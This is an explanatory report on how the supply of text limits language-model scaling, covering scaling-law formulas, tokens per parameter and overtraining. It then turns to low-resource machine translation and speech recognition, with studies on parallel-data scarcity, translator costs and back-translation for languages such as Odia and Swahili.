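# Data limits on scaling: low-resource translation and the supply of human text for large language models

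## What does it mean for a model to run short of data?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means building bigger models and training them on more text with more computing power. A bigger model needs more text to justify its size, so the supply of text can limit how far developers can scale.

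A model can run short of data in two ways. Some tasks have had too few examples from the start. A system that translates between English and a language with little presence online learns best from sentences paired with their translations, and for many languages few such pairs exist. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began with far more text than they could use, but they have grown so fast that their makers may one day need all of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable supply of public text is around 300 trillion tokens. The same simple arithmetic applies to both cases.

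### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a billion tokens is roughly 800 million words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters, N, measures the model's size, and D is the number of training tokens.

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token in text held out of training, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2.7 to about 1 in 15. A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to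 every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 has a loss of about 10.4.

Training compute is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most later work uses. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much as that. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

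C = 6ND

An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. If a developer trains a model for four epochs on a billion tokens, the model processes four billion tokens, of which only one billion are unique. This takes as much compute as training on four billion unique tokens, but the benefit may be smaller.

### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls along smooth curves called power laws as model size, data or compute grows, but that returns diminish when either model size or data grows while the other stays fixed.

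Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted a formula that has since become the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model of the text. People's next words are never fully predictable, so no increase in model size or data removes it. The second term, A/N^α, is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third, B/D^β, is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set how large each penalty is, and the exponents α and β set how quickly it shrinks as N or D grows.

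Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, ten times the data cuts the data penalty roughly in half, and ten times the parameters does the same to the size penalty. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens and can build a model of any size.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
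|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.77 | 1.24 | 3.70 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.35 | 1.24 | 3.28 |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.16 | 1.24 | 3.09 |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.07 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2.69 |

The first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.42, the next by 0.19 and the third by 0.09. However large the model, the loss stays above 2.93, which is E plus the data penalty. In the last row, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on ten times the data reaches about 2.7, which no model can reach on the original billion tokens. Training it takes the same compute as training the 10-billion-parameter model, whose loss is 3.09.

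In the second row, a 1% increase in data would lower the loss almost three times as much as a 1% increase in parameters. Such a model is short of data in a fairly exact sense, and the shortage matters when the developer cannot get more.

The example is an illustration and is not precise enough to forecast a real model's loss to two decimal places. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models trained on general text for less than one epoch, so no token was repeated. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the constants by recovering 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitting the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the errors worse. Their refit has a higher E (1.82) and a data penalty that shrinks faster as data increases (β = 0.37). With these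 constants, the floor in the example moves from 2.93 to about 2.88 and the loss in the last row becomes about 2.63, but the overall pattern is the same.

A more serious worry is that the formula may be less accurate at the extremes. The two largest models in the example have 0.1 and 0.01 tokens per parameter, and almost nobody trains models like that. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of the original runs out of their main fit because the losses were unusually high, in some cases 70% above those of models with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same weakness in two newer sets of training runs. The formula was accurate in the middle of the range but off by several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. They traced the error to the formula's assumption that the two penalties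 add up, and a version in which size and data interact predicted the extremes better. On the original 2022 measurements, though, their version did about as well as the old one.

The formula also can't represent overfitting, in which a model has so much capacity that it memorizes its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Under the formula, a bigger model is always at least slightly better. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using between 10 and 60,000 distinct images, and found that the best achievable loss went up past a certain model size. With all 60,000 images, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. The table therefore probably overstates how well the largest models would do for a developer limited to a billion tokens.

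### How much data is enough?

Most developers of large models start with a compute budget and must decide how to split it between parameters and tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss for that budget is called compute-optimal.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. They estimated that a developer with 100 times the compute should use only about 3.5 times the data. Developers followed this advice for a while. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

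Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. They found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's handling of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers normally lower during a run. The earlier team had used the same schedule for all its models, regardless of the amount of data, and this made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller. According to Videau and colleagues, later studies traced the disagreement to differences in how the teams counted parameters and compute and tuned their training.

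The 2022 team tested its answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The team acknowledged that this was a single comparison at large scale, but the result changed how developers thought about text. Under the new rule, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 205 billion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion, close to the entire estimated public supply.

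The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up in two later checks, although the constants used in the example above do not produce it. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and the published formula, taken alone, implies about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the faulty fit caused this discrepancy, since their refit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever reading they used.

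These checks all rely on the same 2022 experiments, so they are weak evidence that a ratio of 20 holds for other data and other designs. It may not hold, because in one of the two newer sets of runs that Videau and colleagues studied, the best ratio fell as compute grew, and in the other their formula implied that it would rise. A ratio of 20 is a reasonable starting point for rough calculations but not for precise ones.

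Developers often deliberately overtrain models, meaning they use more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. An overtrained model is somewhat worse than the best model the same training compute could have produced, but it is smaller, so it costs less each time someone uses it. That can be worthwhile for a model with many users. "5x" overtraining means five times the optimal ratio, or about 100 tokens per parameter. Since compute depends on parameters times tokens (N times D), a developer with a fixed budget reaches that ratio by using about 2.2 times the data (the square root of 5) and a model 2.2 times smaller.

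According to figures collected by the research institute Epoch AI, Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Meta's Llama 2-70B of 2023 on 29, and Llama 3-70B of 2024 on 214. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, counting only the roughly 3% of its parameters used for any given token. On its *Open-weight models* page, Epoch AI reported that this ratio grew by a factor of 3.1 a year between 2022 and mid-2025 across models whose parameters anyone can download. So developers have been using up text faster than the compute-optimal rule requires.

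Undertraining means using fewer tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, which saves data but wastes compute. In the worked example, the model of 100 billion parameters reaches a loss of 3.00 on 1 billion tokens. By the same formula, a model of 1 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 2.5 billion tokens and a fortieth of the compute. A developer who can find the extra tokens will nearly always prefer to use them, but one who can't has to decide whether reducing the loss by the last few hundredths is worth the extra compute.

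### Quantity, quality and coverage

D counts only tokens. Two datasets of the same size can still produce very different models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether data could hold back very rapid AI progress, helps explain the difference by separating quantity, quality and coverage.

A dataset lacks quantity when the developer needs more of what is already in it, such as more encyclopedia articles. The formula describes this kind of shortage.

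Quality is how well a model can learn a skill from data that already contains it. Forethought's examples include expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems and filtering out bad text. There is no agreed way to measure quality. Villalobos and colleagues use what they call a fairly vague definition, by which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance. This is workable, but a developer learns how good the data is only after training on it. The scaling law has no separate term for quality, which is absorbed into the fitted constants. Quality can also change the best split between parameters and tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that fewer tokens per parameter were optimal when the data was better.

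Coverage is missing when the data does not show a skill or a body of knowledge. A model may be trained on thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no examples of the steps someone takes to build one, and more spreadsheets would not help much. Kaplan and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training set, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, even as better models improved on every kind of text. Those texts were all ordinary written English, and a language or trade that is nearly absent from the training data is a much larger gap in coverage.

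The two shortages also differ in this respect. A translation model for a language with little digital text is short of quantity first, and also of coverage if the few existing translations all come from one source, such as a parliament's records. For general-purpose models, the estimate of 300 trillion tokens measures quantity, with an allowance for filtering out poor text, but does not cover the text's subject matter. Forethought gives the example of AI research, where code is abundant but data showing good judgment about which experiments to run is much scarcer.

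## Why might a larger model not pay off for translation and other narrow tasks?

For years, developers who wanted to translate between two languages trained a model from scratch using only parallel data (sentences paired with their translations). If there are few pairs, most of a large model's capacity is wasted, and the developer may do better to spend money on translators than on a larger model.

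### How much parallel data is there?

Most parallel data comes from parliamentary proceedings, news commentary, film subtitles, multilingual websites and other text translated for purposes other than training a model. Researchers collect the documents, match each one with its translation and pair up the sentences.

OPUS, a public collection of translated text, holds about 103 billion sentence pairs in 1,038 languages, and 26% of it comes from film and television subtitles. About 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are missing, and even a language included in a large collection may have very little text. *Evaluating Multiway Multilingual NMT in the Turkic Languages* (2021) describes an earlier corpus of more than 500 languages in which most of the 14 Turkic languages had either a few hundred examples or about a dozen.

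The best-served language pairs have far more data than the rest. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021) used 2.2 billion English–German sentence pairs that Google had gathered from the web. *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages* (2021), which pooled public data with contributions from individuals and groups, had 787,600 sentence pairs for English–Azerbaijani, 64,500 for English–Bashkir and 11,300 for English–Altai. The German corpus was almost 200,000 times the size of the Altai one.

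The usable amount of data can be far smaller than these nominal sizes. Khamis (2026), in *Navigating Data Scarcity in Low-Resource English-Tatar Translation using LLM Fine-Tuning*, examined the English–Tatar data in OPUS for a translation competition entry. The WikiMatrix and NLLB collections contained Russian and Turkish text labelled as Tatar. In GNOME and XLEnt, the English and Tatar sides were often unrelated. Only Tatoeba was reasonably reliable, and after removing duplicates, empty lines and text in the wrong language, Khamis had 1,193 pairs left.

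Khamis gives no error rates for the rejected collections, so they may still contain some good Tatar. They may also be much better for other languages. But the four make up about a quarter of all the pairs in OPUS, so the headline total may overstate the amount of usable data.

A corpus can also look large because machines wrote part of it. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) describes a Russian–Bashkir corpus of 9.7 million pairs that combines real translations with back-translated ones, where a translation system produced one side of the pair.

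### What the scaling laws predict

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how a translation model's loss depends on its size and its data. Kaplan had led the 2020 study of language models, and the team took its formula from there:

L = [(a/N)^(α/β) + b/D]^β

Here D is measured in bytes of parallel data, and a and b are fitted constants. As in the general loss formula, one term is for model size and the other for data. With a very large model, the first term vanishes and the loss falls as D^(−β), while with unlimited data it falls as N^(−α). The formula has no constant term like the E in the general formula, so it can't hold indefinitely as N and D both grow.

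One study trained models with 393,000 to 56 million parameters to translate Russian, German and Chinese into English, using about 40,000 to 50 million lines of text. The parameter exponent α was 0.11 to 0.13, and the data exponent β was 0.35 to 0.43. Doubling the data therefore cuts the loss by 22% to 26% when data is the bottleneck, while doubling the parameters cuts it by only 7% to 9% when model size is the bottleneck.

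These exponents changed by at most 0.026 when the team refitted the formula using only models trained on small fractions of the data. A developer can therefore estimate them with little data before committing to a large project.

Below about 40,000 pairs, the law at first seemed to fail. The loss levelled off at 7.8, which is worse than the roughly 7 that a model can reach using word frequencies alone. The cause was probably the vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about half of which never appeared in datasets that small. With a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, the loss followed the power law again.

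Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, worked with much more data, from 500,000 to 512 million English–German pairs, and with models of 170 million to 800 million parameters. For a model of a given size they fitted

L = A(1/D + c)^β

where D is now in millions of sentence pairs. The constant c reflects the limits of the model, and it shrinks as the model grows. When 1/D is much greater than c, data is the bottleneck and a larger model hardly helps. When 1/D is much smaller than c, the model is the bottleneck and more data hardly helps. The changeover comes at roughly D = 1/c.

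For a standard model of about 300 million parameters, the fit gave c = 0.057 and β = 0.285, which puts the changeover at about 17.5 million pairs. The formula then gives the following reductions in loss.

| Sentence pairs | Reduction from doubling the data | Most that any larger model could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 17% | 0.8% |
| 5 million | 13% | 7% |
| 17.5 million | 8% | 18% |
| 500 million | 0.5% | 62% |

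The last column gives an upper limit, calculated by setting c to zero. Real models fall short of it because c also includes some loss that no model can remove. In the top row, even the upper limit is tiny. The Bashkir and Altai corpora are smaller than any that Bansal and colleagues tested, so applying the formula to them is an extrapolation, but nothing in the formula suggests that the balance would shift back towards model size.

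The team mainly tested whether better data or a better design would change the exponent β, the rate at which a model benefits from more data, and found that they mostly didn't. When two set-ups have the same β and data is short, the worse one needs a fixed multiple of the data to match the better one. By the fitted constants, a model with half of its network replaced by an older design needs about 8% more data to catch up.

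Filtering had a larger effect. The ParaCrawl web corpus for English–German has about 750 million pairs after light cleaning, and a standard filter leaves about 300 million. A model needs about 1.8 times as much unfiltered data to match the filtered data. The unfiltered corpus is about 2.5 times as large, so a developer who is short of data would do slightly better to keep all of it. This applies to ordinary web noise in a language pair with plenty of data. Keeping everything would be risky for a corpus like the Tatar one, where the text may be in the wrong language.

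The team also deliberately damaged clean data by replacing characters, deleting words and mismatching sentences. Damaging the source side had the same effect as removing about a third of the data. Damaging the target side, which the model learns to write, was like removing about two thirds, and even very large amounts of damaged data did not bring the loss down to the level reached with clean data. The exponent got clearly worse only with back-translated data, falling from 0.27 to 0.20.

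### Does size pay when data is plentiful?

With 2.2 billion pairs, Ghorbani and colleagues had enough data to study model size alone. Their models, most of them between about 200 million and 3 billion parameters, had two parts: an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Total size did not predict the loss well, because it mattered which part the parameters were in. The team fitted

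L = E + A/(N₁^p₁ × N₂^p₂)

where N₁ is the number of parameters in the encoder, N₂ is the number in the decoder and E is again the floor. The decoder's exponent p₂ was larger than the encoder's on every test set, so adding to the decoder lowered the loss more. For a fixed total, the best share for the encoder is p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Developers don't need to hit this exactly. Giving both parts the same number of layers puts about 55% of the parameters in the decoder, and this did almost as well as the best split. Nor is loss the whole story, since at the same loss, models with larger encoders produced better translations.

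How much a larger model helped depended on whether the test sentences were originally written in the source or the target language. In some test sets, the source text was original and the target text was a professional translation. Translated text tends to be plainer and more uniform than original writing, so it is easier to predict. On these sets, a model 2.5 times the size of the team's 12-layer baseline was already within 0.05 of the lowest achievable loss, and the team saw no benefit beyond a few hundred million parameters. When the target text was the original, getting that close would take a model 11 times the size of the baseline.

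The team also scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU scores on the sets with naturally written source text began to fall above a certain model size, even though data was abundant and the loss kept improving. A second measure, BLEURT, showed the same pattern. The sets with naturally written source text are probably the more relevant tests, because that is what people usually give a translation system.

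### A test on very small datasets

Signoroni, Rychlý and Signoroni (2025) tested this question directly in *Efficient Architectures For Low-Resource Machine Translation*, using four corpora of 21,000 to 50,000 translation pairs each. Three were real low-resource cases: English to Akkadian (an ancient language of Mesopotamia), German to Lower Sorbian (a Slavic minority language in Germany) and English to Manipuri (a language of north-east India). The fourth simulated a low-resource case with a random sample of 50,000 English–Italian pairs.

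In the larger of two experiments, the team trained 131 designs on each corpus, 524 models in all, in three size classes centred on about 9 million, 48 million and 184 million parameters. They scored the output with ChrF, which resembles BLEU but compares sequences of characters. They also proposed an efficiency score:

PIES = parameters in millions / ChrF

A lower PIES is better. For Lower Sorbian, the model with the best translations scored 3.74 and the most efficient one scored 0.20.

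| Language pair | Sentence pairs | Best translations: size | ChrF | Most efficient: size | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Akkadian | 45,269 | 176 million | 43.4 | 8.9 million | 38.8 |
| German–Lower Sorbian | 40,194 | 193 million | 51.6 | 8.9 million | 44.0 |
| English–Italian (simulated) | 50,000 | 193 million | 47.9 | 8.9 million | 45.3 |
| English–Manipuri | 21,287 | 160 million | 49.9 | 8.9 million | 44.5 |

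Signoroni and colleagues concluded that small models can match much larger ones at a fraction of the cost. Their closest match was for English–Italian, where a model with 6.3 million parameters scored 45.2 and one with 251 million scored 45.6. "Match" is too strong for their other results, since small models scored between 1% and 15% lower across the two experiments and a large model always gave the best translations.

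PIES doesn't settle the matter, because it favours small models almost by construction. Size varied about twentyfold between the models in the table and ChrF varied much less, so the score mostly ranks models by size. But the comparison may also slightly favour the large models, because the team tried 60 large designs and only 13 small ones per corpus, so the large models had more chances to score well by luck.

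These results suggest that a larger model brings a modest gain on such corpora, and only with the right design. Very deep models did badly. The average ChrF was 33.9 over all 524 models, but 42.1 among those with 6 to 18 layers in total. One design with 46 million parameters averaged 45.5 over the four pairs, about halfway between the best small design (42.9) and the average of the four best large models (48.2).

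### Paying for parameters or for translators

Suppose a developer has fewer than 50,000 pairs and some money to spend. Gordon and colleagues estimated what more translations would buy. They found that BLEU rises roughly exponentially as the loss L falls:

BLEU ≈ S × e^(−kL)

S and k are constants that depend on the language pair and the set-up. Combining this formula with the data law gives a predicted BLEU score for any amount of data. Assuming a translator charges $0.10 a word, $60,000 pays for about 600,000 words. For Tagalog–English and Swahili–English, that would roughly double the existing data, and the predicted gain is 10 to 15 BLEU points.

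This would be a very large gain, but it is a projection that nobody checked by buying the translations. The link between loss and BLEU is noisy when scores are low, as they are for these languages. The team recommended buying data in small batches and updating the forecast each time. They also warned that the test text for such languages usually covers a narrow range of subjects, so a high score doesn't mean the system translates well in general.

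A larger model, by comparison, costs very little to train at this scale. Signoroni and colleagues used about 4,200 hours of processor time for roughly 600 models, or about seven hours each, which comes to tens of dollars per model if a processor rents for a few dollars an hour. So a developer with a small corpus should probably try some larger models before hiring anyone. Going from 9 million parameters to nearly 200 million added between 2.5 and 7.6 ChrF points, but by the data scaling law, further increases in size should add little. A larger model also costs more to run.

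An additional translation helps most when the corpus is small. Under the scaling law that Bansal and colleagues fitted, adding one sentence pair to a corpus of 50,000 lowers the loss several hundred times as much as adding one to a corpus of 5 million. Buying data therefore becomes less attractive as a corpus grows. Each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, and at $0.10 a word it would cost over $20 million to reach 17.5 million pairs, the point at which the size of a 300-million-parameter model starts to matter as much as its data.

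So hiring translators makes the most sense for a language with tens of thousands of sentence pairs, and much less for one with tens of millions. It also depends on finding translators at that price, which may be hard for a language with few speakers.

### Does the same hold for speech recognition?

Speech recognition has a similar problem, because a system needs recordings paired with accurate transcripts. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. They measure its accuracy by the character error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per hundred.

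The largest model, with 7 billion parameters in the part that processes sound, had an error rate below 10% in 95% of the 1,130 languages with at least ten hours of transcribed audio. Among the 546 languages with less than ten hours, only 36% had an error rate below 10%, and the average was 18%. The same model handled both groups, so its size can't explain the difference.

The amount of data may not explain all of it either. Many of the languages with more audio have clean recordings of people reading religious texts, while much of the audio for the scarcest languages is spontaneous speech with background noise, which is harder to transcribe.

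A controlled comparison gives better evidence. Meta paid for new recordings in several hundred languages, aiming for ten hours in each, and supported volunteers who recorded more. It then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one with the new recordings and one without. In languages with no earlier transcribed audio, the new data cut the error rate from 47.0% to 22.6%. In 13 languages that already had some, the rate fell from 39.5% to 11.5%, probably because the older recordings were so unlike natural speech.

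Such recordings, like translations, sometimes cannot be bought at any price. For some languages, Meta's contractors could not find enough suitable speakers. The team also had outsiders check samples from 206 languages, and they found material filed under the wrong language for 20 of them.

This agrees with the translation results, but making the model larger also helped. On recordings that Meta had commissioned, going from 0.3 billion to 7 billion parameters cut the error rate from 26.4% to 20.8%. That gain is smaller than the one from the new recordings, but much larger than we would expect from the translation scaling laws with so little transcribed audio.

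The likely reason is that, before training these models on transcripts, Meta had trained them on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech by having them fill in hidden stretches of sound. A large model can use its capacity on all of that audio and then needs the transcripts only to connect sounds with spelling.

An experiment by Keren and colleagues on 11 languages, each with five to ten hours of transcribed audio, fits this explanation. They adapted models to one language at a time. For models previously trained only on untranscribed speech, going from 0.3 billion to 3 billion parameters cut the average error rate from 12.6% to 8.6%, and the larger model was better in all 11 languages. For models also trained on transcripts from all 1,600 languages, the same increase cut the error rate only from 10.3% to 9.8%. This second group was trained for far fewer steps, which may have limited its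 larger models.

The case against larger models therefore assumes that the model learns only from the task's own data. This was true of the translation models in the scaling studies, which were trained from scratch on sentence pairs alone, but it is not true of models already trained on large amounts of other text. Tyurin (2026), in *DevLake at LoResMT 2026*, compared three such models on Russian–Bashkir and found that the deciding factor was whether their earlier training had included Bashkir. Dikov (2026), in *Machine Translation for Low Resource Turkic Languages*, won the same competition for English–Tatar, where Khamis could find only 1,193 clean pairs, by giving Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro a few examples in its instructions. This approach scored 56.7 on a variant of ChrF, against 25.2 for an open-source baseline.

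## How can researchers make more translation data?

A language with few translations often has a fair amount of ordinary text, such as news sites, books and an edition of Wikipedia. Researchers call this monolingual data. Their most popular way of making new sentence pairs is back-translation, which starts from this data. They can also get translations from a stronger model, search the web for existing ones, or pay people for a small number of good ones.

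### Back-translation

Suppose a developer wants to translate English into Odia, a language of eastern India, and has a few sentence pairs and many untranslated Odia sentences. Back-translation takes four steps:

1. Train a model on the pairs in the reverse direction, from Odia to English.
2. Use it to translate the untranslated Odia sentences into English.
3. Pair each machine-written English sentence with the Odia sentence it came from.
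4. Train the English-to-Odia model on these pairs together with the real ones.

In the last step, the model reads possibly clumsy English and has to produce the Odia sentence that a person wrote.

Researchers had tried back-translation by 2009 with older phrase-based systems, which assembled translations from short stored phrases. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch applied it to neural networks in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015). They back-translated 3.6 million German news sentences, which took about a week on one graphics processor, and added them to 4.2 million real English–German pairs. BLEU scores on news rose by 2.8 to 3.4 points. A phrase-based system gained only 0.7 points from the same extra data.

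Turkish to English had only 320,000 real pairs, and adding 3.2 million back-translated sentences raised the score by 2.7 points on average. Not all of that gain came from the new text, since back-translating the English side of the existing pairs also raised the score by 1.7 points. The small model had been memorizing its training pairs, and a second, differently worded source for each English sentence made that harder. When pairs are scarce, then, a good part of the benefit may come from reduced overfitting.

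### Why the human sentence has to be the target

A translation model learns to write by imitating the target side of its training pairs, so it learns to make any mistakes that side contains. Mistakes on the source side instead give it practice at reading odd input. Bansal and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when they deliberately damaged clean data.

Sennrich and colleagues measured how much the quality of back-translations matters. They translated the same German text into English with several models, the best of which scored 6 BLEU points higher than the worst. The English-to-German systems trained on these translations differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

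The German sentences still need source text, though. When the team paired each one with a blank source, this added only about half a point. With too many such examples, the model's output began to depend less on the input.

In self-distillation, the model translates a human-written sentence and then trains to reproduce its own translation. As in back-translation, each pair contains one human sentence and one machine translation, but here the machine translation is the target. If the model writes poor Odia, it learns to reproduce those errors, and the next round starts from a worse model.

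### How close do back-translated pairs come to real ones?

In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), Edunov, Ott and colleagues started with 640,000 real English–German sentence pairs and added about 4.5 million more. The added pairs were either entirely real or back-translated, meaning that the German was real and a model had translated it into English. On news, adding back-translated pairs achieved 83% of the gain from adding real ones, and on a mixture of parliamentary and web text it achieved 67%. The model that produced the English had learned from 640,000 pairs, so back-translation should help less for a language with only a few thousand.

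How the reverse model chooses words also matters. Beam search keeps several likely partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete one, while sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Training on 5.2 million real pairs alone gave an average BLEU score of 31.0. Adding 24 million back-translated sentences raised it to 31.8 with beam search and 33.5 with sampling. Beam search produces sentences that are too regular, so the model learns less from them. Randomly deleting, blanking out and swapping words in the beam search output raised its score to 33.4, which shows that a model can tolerate this much disorder in its source sentences.

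With only 80,000 real pairs, the result was the opposite, and beam search worked better than random choices. The reverse model was now poor, with a BLEU score of 13.5 compared with 28.3 for the model trained on all the pairs. Random choices probably made its bad translations useless.

### A test with 1,000 pairs

Most of this work used translation models trained from scratch on tens of thousands of sentence pairs or more. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) asked whether back-translation still helps a general-purpose language model that knows only a little of the language. They gave Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model 1,000 sentence pairs and 40,000 monolingual sentences per language, for English-Odia and English-Swahili translation.

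BackTransLLM uses one model to translate in both directions. The model trains on one batch of real pairs and four batches of back-translations, then switches direction. It generates the back-translations during training, so they improve as the model does.

The main alternative was continued pretraining, in which the model first learns to predict the same monolingual sentences as ordinary text and then trains on the 1,000 pairs. This also keeps human text as the target, but the monolingual text does not directly teach the model how the two languages correspond. Another model was trained on 10,000 pairs and no monolingual text.

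The team scored translations from 0 to 100 with XCOMET-XXL, a model that compares each translation with the source sentence and a reference translation. They tested on sentences from the same collections as the training data ("in domain") and on FLORES-200, a standard set of human translations in about 200 languages.

| Direction and test | 1,000 pairs alone | Continued pretraining | 10,000 pairs | Back-translation, sampling | Back-translation, beam search |
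|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Odia, in domain | 42.1 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| English–Odia, FLORES-200 | 30.6 | 37.2 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| Odia–English, in domain | 45.2 | 57.3 | 61.5 | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| Odia–English, FLORES-200 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 47.1 | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| English–Swahili, in domain | 42.1 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| English–Swahili, FLORES-200 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
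| Swahili–English, in domain | 60.1 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.6 |
| Swahili–English, FLORES-200 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 63.4 |

With beam search, back-translation scored higher than using ten times as many translation pairs in every row. It also scored higher than continued pretraining in every case except Swahili to English on FLORES-200, where it scored half a point lower.

With sampling, back-translation was better for translating into Odia and Swahili, while continued pretraining was better into English, by between 2 and 12 points. On FLORES-200, sampled back-translation into English was slightly worse than training on the pairs alone. This is probably because back-translation into English needs machine-written Odia or Swahili as the source, and the model writes those languages badly. Sampling's random choices add more errors to that text. This matches what Edunov and colleagues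 found with 80,000 pairs.

Self-distillation failed. After three rounds, 99% of the outputs into Odia contained no Odia script. Most were in English, including some that copied the source. They still scored between 30 and 42 on XCOMET-XXL, because it doesn't check which language a translation is in. Their score on ChrF++, a version of ChrF that also compares words, fell to 0.5, from 7.2 for the untrained model. The outputs into Swahili were in the right language, but they scored below the untrained model on every measure.

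That comparison is a little unfair, since the self-distilled model never trained on the 1,000 pairs and saw at most one example in its instructions. A fairer comparison is with back-translation without any pairs, which the team also tried. It didn't collapse, scoring 19.4 on ChrF++ when translating into Odia, but its XCOMET-XXL score of 23.1 was barely above the untrained model's 20.1. With 100 pairs, the XCOMET-XXL score reached 57.7. So back-translation needs some real pairs to get started, but perhaps not many.

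The Odia results also call for caution because the main Odia collection consists of English sentences that Google's Gemini translated. Most of the "human" Odia text therefore came from a machine, and so did the in-domain test. FLORES-200 is the better guide for Odia, where the lead over continued pretraining shrinks from 14 points on the in-domain test to 7. The result doesn't depend on Gemini's Odia, though, because the lead in Swahili is about 20 points on both tests, and the Swahili text came from a news collection and the web.

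The monolingual text also came mostly from the same collections as the pairs, an unusual convenience. When Bathla and colleagues used web text instead, with sampling, the in-domain score for translation into Odia fell only from 66.3 to 62.2 with the best web source. For Assamese, a language of north-east India, most of the benefit disappeared. The score was 36.6 with the pairs alone, 46.4 with text from the same collection and 38.6 with web text. Adding more text helped less and less, and doubling the Odia supply from 40,000 to 80,000 sentences added 1.6 points.

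Human rankings agreed with the automatic scores. For both Odia and Sanskrit, three annotators ranked translations of 110 English sentences without knowing which system had produced each one. All three put sampled back-translation first on average, narrowly ahead of the model with 10,000 pairs.

A run with beam search took 72 hours on eight processors, 24 times the processor time of continued pretraining. The team did not test whether continued pretraining would improve with more processor time. At a few dollars per processor-hour, a run costs perhaps one or two thousand dollars. Another 9,000 translated sentence pairs would cost about $18,000 at $0.10 a word, assuming 20 words to a sentence.

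### Having a stronger model write the pairs

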